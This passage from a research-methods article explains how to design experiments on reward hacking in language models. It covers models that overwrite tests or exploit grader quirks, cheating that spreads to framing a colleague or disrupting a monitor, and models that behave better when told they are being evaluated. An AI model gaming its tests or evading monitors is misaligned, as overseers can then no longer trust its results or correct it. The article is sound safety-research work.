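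Langosco and colleagues also counted how often agents died or got stuck, which would be a sign of lost ability. An experiment on exploits needs a similar check, such as how many problems the model solves when the exploit is unavailable. The researchers also found direct evidence of habit. The part of the agent that predicted future reward gave its highest prediction next to the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where it predicted the most reward.

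### Side effects of learning to cheat

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment in 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

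Cheating, which earned reward, appeared fairly consistently. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them under most settings of the KL penalty. When the models knew of the exploits only from invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour, which earned no reward, varied much more. Two runs of Olmo-7B differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run. On a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, the first run misbehaved 65% of the time and the second 39%. On a test about disrupting a monitor, the first misbehaved less often than the second, at 4% versus 10%.

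The researchers also ran the same training with the exploits disabled. Olmo-7B still drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, which makes it less certain that learning to cheat caused the model's other misbehaviour. In Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the invented documents had increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. Without these comparisons, the researchers might have attributed all of the misbehaviour to reward hacking.

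### What can hide a real effect

An experiment may find no effect because the model never tries the exploit, because GRPO's division by the spread of rewards cancels the difference between a small reward and a large one, or because the run ends too early. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on answers scored by another language model. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They tested four features on two sets of tasks. Exploitation began at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478 in six of the eight combinations and never began in the other two. If they had stopped at step 200, they would have found exploitation in only three combinations, although the bonus was the same in all eight.

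The onset also depends on how the researcher defines it. Wang, Hao and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds, one for the average bonus and one for how common the feature was among high-scoring answers. In one run, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the pair.

The final rate of cheating can also be misleading, because a measurement at a single late step could catch the model either while it is cheating or after it has stopped. In one of the UK institute's Olmo-32B runs, the model learned to cheat and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to almost nothing before the model learned to cheat again. Golechha and colleagues don't know why.

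### What can imitate one

A very large exploit reward can keep a model trained with GRPO from learning the honest task. Its honest attempts then earn less reward, which further increases the incentive to exploit. Some of the slope in a plot of exploit rate against exploit reward then comes from the model being worse at programming.

Testing each model throughout training with the exploit unavailable would reveal this. Starting from a model that has already learned most of what it can about the honest task also helps, since there is less learning left to disrupt. Comparing hard and easy problems also requires measuring the starting model's exploit rate at both difficulties, because the finished models that Roth and colleagues tested cheated more on harder games without any training in between.

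The wording of a prompt can affect a model's behavior as much as the payoff does. Khalifa and colleagues added a line hinting at a loophole to every training prompt for two Qwen models. Both models exploited the loophole almost every time during training, but rarely did so after the researchers removed the line. A researcher who trained a model with the payoffs in its prompt and tested it without them might see a similar drop and mistake it for a response to the payoffs.

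### A worked experiment

Suppose a researcher trains a model on programming problems, which the model can exploit by overwriting the tests. A working program earns a reward of 1 and a failed attempt earns 0. The exploit always works and earns −1, 0, 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the run. Some runs use hard problems, which the starting model solves 20% of the time, and others use easier ones, which it solves 50% of the time. The table shows the payoff gap at the start of training.

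| Exploit's reward | Gap on hard problems | Gap on easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +1.8 | +1.5 |

The reward of 0.5 is especially informative. At first, the exploit earns more reward than honest work only on hard problems, so a model that follows incentives should start to use it there. On easier problems, honest work earns more as soon as the model improves. If the model later solves more than half of the hard problems, it should use the exploit less there too. It is hard to see why a malfunction would follow this pattern.

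The prompt states the payoff for each outcome in half of the runs and leaves the payoffs out in the other half. Both versions mention the test file equally prominently, so that stating the payoffs doesn't also make the exploit easier to find. Combining five rewards, two difficulties and two prompts gives 20 conditions.

The researcher first fine-tunes the model on a few examples of cheating until it overwrites the tests in about 1% of attempts, and starts every run from that copy. From the first step, a batch of 256 attempts contains two or three exploits on average. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward without dividing by the spread of rewards, so the size of the reward can affect training. A few extra runs at each difficulty use random rewards.

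There are three things to measure:

- **Onset.** This could be the first step at which the exploit rate, averaged over ten steps, reaches 10%. A run that never gets there goes down as "not by step 1,000", because recording 1,000 would treat it as a late onset.
- **Final rate.** The researcher averages the exploit rate over the last 50 steps, to avoid relying on one unusual moment.
- **Decline.** When a run's exploit rate first reaches 50%, the researcher copies the model and continues training the copy with the exploit's reward set to zero.

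Copying every model at the same exploit rate makes the declines comparable. A model that exploits 99.9% of the time has few honest attempts left to reinforce, so its exploit rate would fall slowly however large the exploit's reward had been. With the exploit's reward at zero, the payoff gap is minus the honest success rate. If the model still solves 50% of the easier problems and 20% of the hard ones, then by the growth equation its exploit rate should start to fall 2.5 times as fast on the easier problems.

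In a matched arm, the researcher states the same payoffs in a prompt to the starting model, without training it. The researcher then prompts the trained models in the same way, changing the stated payoffs while keeping the weights fixed. The table lists the results to expect if the exploit is a habit, if the model is reward-seeking, or if it is malfunctioning.

| Change | Habit | Reward-seeking | Plain malfunction |
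|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit earns more during training | Earlier onset; high final rate if the gap stays positive | Same as habit | No consistent change |
| The exploit earns 0.5 | Spreads mainly on hard problems | Same as habit | Frequency unrelated to the sign of the gap |
| The training prompt states the payoffs | Little difference | Earlier onset if the exploit pays better; less cheating if it doesn't | Little difference |
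| The exploit's reward drops to zero and training continues | Fades | Fades, and sooner if the prompt states the change | Same course as if the reward had stayed |
| A prompt tells the trained model that the exploit now costs a point | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| A prompt states the payoffs to the untrained model | No graded response | Graded response only if the model sought reward before training | No graded response |

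Researchers have to vary the training reward to tell a habit from a malfunction, and vary the payoff stated in the prompt to tell it from reward-seeking. A real model may also fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, it might cheat out of habit on familiar problems and reason about the grader on new ones.

The prompt rows are the least certain. The payoff stays the same throughout each run, so training gives the model no reason to use the stated payoff unless extra runs vary it from problem to problem. The model may also treat a new payoff as a sign that it is being tested. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one cheating model it was under evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically, though they had few samples. A useful control would therefore mention an evaluation without stating any payoffs.

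### Runs are the unit of evidence

A run of this kind produces hundreds of thousands of outputs, but they aren't independent evidence about the payoff's effect. They all come from one set of weights that is updated throughout the run, so a few exploits found by chance early on can make every later exploit more likely.

In the random-reward experiment by Mao and colleagues, a single run accounted for nearly all of an average gain. With one set of stored answers, the later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80% accuracy, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point each on average. Runs also differed in an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, where 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

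Now suppose that 3 of 10 runs learn the exploit when it earns 0.5, and 8 of 10 when it earns 2. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the reward made no difference. In total, 11 of the 20 runs learn the exploit. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 11, and 5,860 of them put three or fewer in the low-reward group. Counting splits at least as uneven in the other direction doubles this to 11,720. The two-sided p-value is 11,720/167,960, or about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

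If the researcher instead counted 1,000 outputs from each run, and the runs that learned the exploit used it in every output, the comparison would be 3,000 out of 10,000 against 8,000 out of 10,000. That is a difference of about 71 standard errors, with a p-value of practically zero. But the researcher would learn almost nothing from the extra outputs about what an eleventh run would do.

With 20 runs per condition and the same proportions (6 against 16), p falls to about 0.004. If the true probabilities were 30% and 80%, an experiment with ten runs per condition would reach p < 0.05 only about 43% of the time. The full design has more statistical power because the researcher can look for a trend across all five rewards and compare onset times as well as final outcomes.

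*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Even many runs of one model can't show whether the result applies to other models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

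The prompt arm has only one untrained model, so the natural unit of analysis is the problem. Several answers to the same problem aren't independent, and neither are successive tasks if the agent remembers earlier ones. Roth and colleagues found that agents whose memory carried over between games tended to keep cheating once they had started.

### Many runs or cheap prompts

Ten runs in each of the 20 conditions make 200 runs. With 1,000 steps per run and 256 attempts per step, training takes about 51 million attempts, plus the compute needed to update the weights. Stating the payoffs to the untrained model takes 10,000 attempts, about one five-thousandth as many, if it gets 1,000 problems for each combination of five payoffs and two difficulties.

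Prompt tests are a good place to start because they take fewer resources than training runs. They can measure how often the model cheats before training and whether it responds to stated payoffs. But a payoff can have no effect on a model's behavior when stated in a prompt and still have a strong effect when used in training, as happened with Mohamadi and colleagues' small medical model. Even a very large prompt test therefore can't replace the training runs.

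To save compute, the experiment could start with 60 runs on the hard problems, leaving the payoffs out of the prompt and testing exploit rewards of 0, 0.5 and 2 in 20 runs each. These runs would show whether use of the exploit depends on its training reward. The model must be small enough to train many times but capable enough to carry out the exploit. The 100 runs with payoffs in the prompt can wait for these results, because their main use is to distinguish habit from reward-seeking, a question that arises only if the training reward has an effect.
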